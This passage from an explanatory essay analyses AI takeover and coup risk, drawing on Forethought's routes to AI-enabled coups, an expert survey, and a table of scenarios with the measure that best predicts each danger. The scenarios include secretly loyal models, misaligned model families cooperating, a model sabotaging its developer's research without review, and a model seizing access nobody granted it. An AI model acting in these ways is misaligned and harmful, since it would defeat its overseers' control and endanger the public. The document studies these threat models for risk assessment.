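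The chance of taking over a system also depends on who is defending it. Forethought argues that it would be hard for a small group to take over a country if everyone had equally strong AI, because groups could keep each other in check. An attacker's lead over defenders is therefore a better measure of the risk than its capability alone. A developer that keeps its best model to itself may increase that lead, unless it also uses the model to help others strengthen their defences.

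### People who use a family's reach

A coup by people with obedient AI differs from a takeover by a misaligned model because the AI may do exactly what the person in charge intends. Fixing misalignment therefore wouldn't prevent such a coup. Forethought describes three routes to one, and the model's reach matters differently in each.

A head of state could openly require military and government AI to obey them personally. Leaders today need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an illegal order, but obedient AI could replace those people. One model family's share is a poor measure of this danger, since models from five developers could all obey the same leader. The number of important posts under that leader's control is a better measure. It need not be large, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

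The head of an AI company could instead give its models a secret loyalty. Those models would appear to serve their customers while working for the executive, and could pass the loyalty on to their successors. The family's action footprint matters a great deal in this case. Copies of a misaligned model may struggle to agree on a goal or when to act, but the executive could choose both for secretly loyal copies. The same footprint could therefore be more dangerous if the family is secretly loyal to one person than if it is misaligned.

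With exclusive access to a much stronger model, a small group may need no prior reach at all.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would limit what one company's secretly loyal models could do, but wouldn't stop a commander whom all the models obey. It could even make it easier for a government to drop a supplier that refuses its demands, as the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

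The two dangers can also overlap. Forethought points out that a coup leader might unknowingly rely on a misaligned model, which could later take power for itself.

Experts take the concentration of power at least as seriously as misalignment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts about harms over the following five years. They put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-driven concentration of power at 18%, and from misalignment at about 17%, if governments and companies took no extra precautions. With practical precautions, the figures fell to 11% and 9%. These differences are too small to rank the two risks. The power category also includes growing inequality, and the survey counts any financial loss above $100 billion as a catastrophe, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance of a coup.

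### The best measure for each scenario

| Scenario | Quantity that best predicts the danger | Why the family's share of customers can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One misaligned family acts through its customers' systems | The family's action footprint, and its dependence footprint for how long people would take to remove it | It doesn't show what the models can do or how hard they are to replace |
| People gradually lose influence to AI | The share of work and decisions, across all families, that no longer needs people | Many small families can replace people as completely as one large family |
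| Misaligned families cooperate | The combined action footprint of the families able to work together | Each family may look small on its own |
| A shared weakness makes several families fail at once | The combined action footprint of the families with that weakness | Different developers may use the same safety methods |
| A model sabotages its developer | The amount of research, training and security work it does there without effective review | A model can have this access before it has any customers |
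| A misaligned model is far more capable than its opponents | Its lead over the people and AI systems defending against it | The model can take access that nobody gave it |
| A leader openly commands obedient AI | The share of military and government posts held by AI that obeys that person | Models from several developers can obey the same person |
| A company's leader gives its models a secret loyalty | The action footprint of the affected models and their successors | It doesn't show which models have authority or carry the loyalty |
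| A small group keeps the strongest AI for itself | The group's lead over everyone else in AI capability | The group may have no customers |
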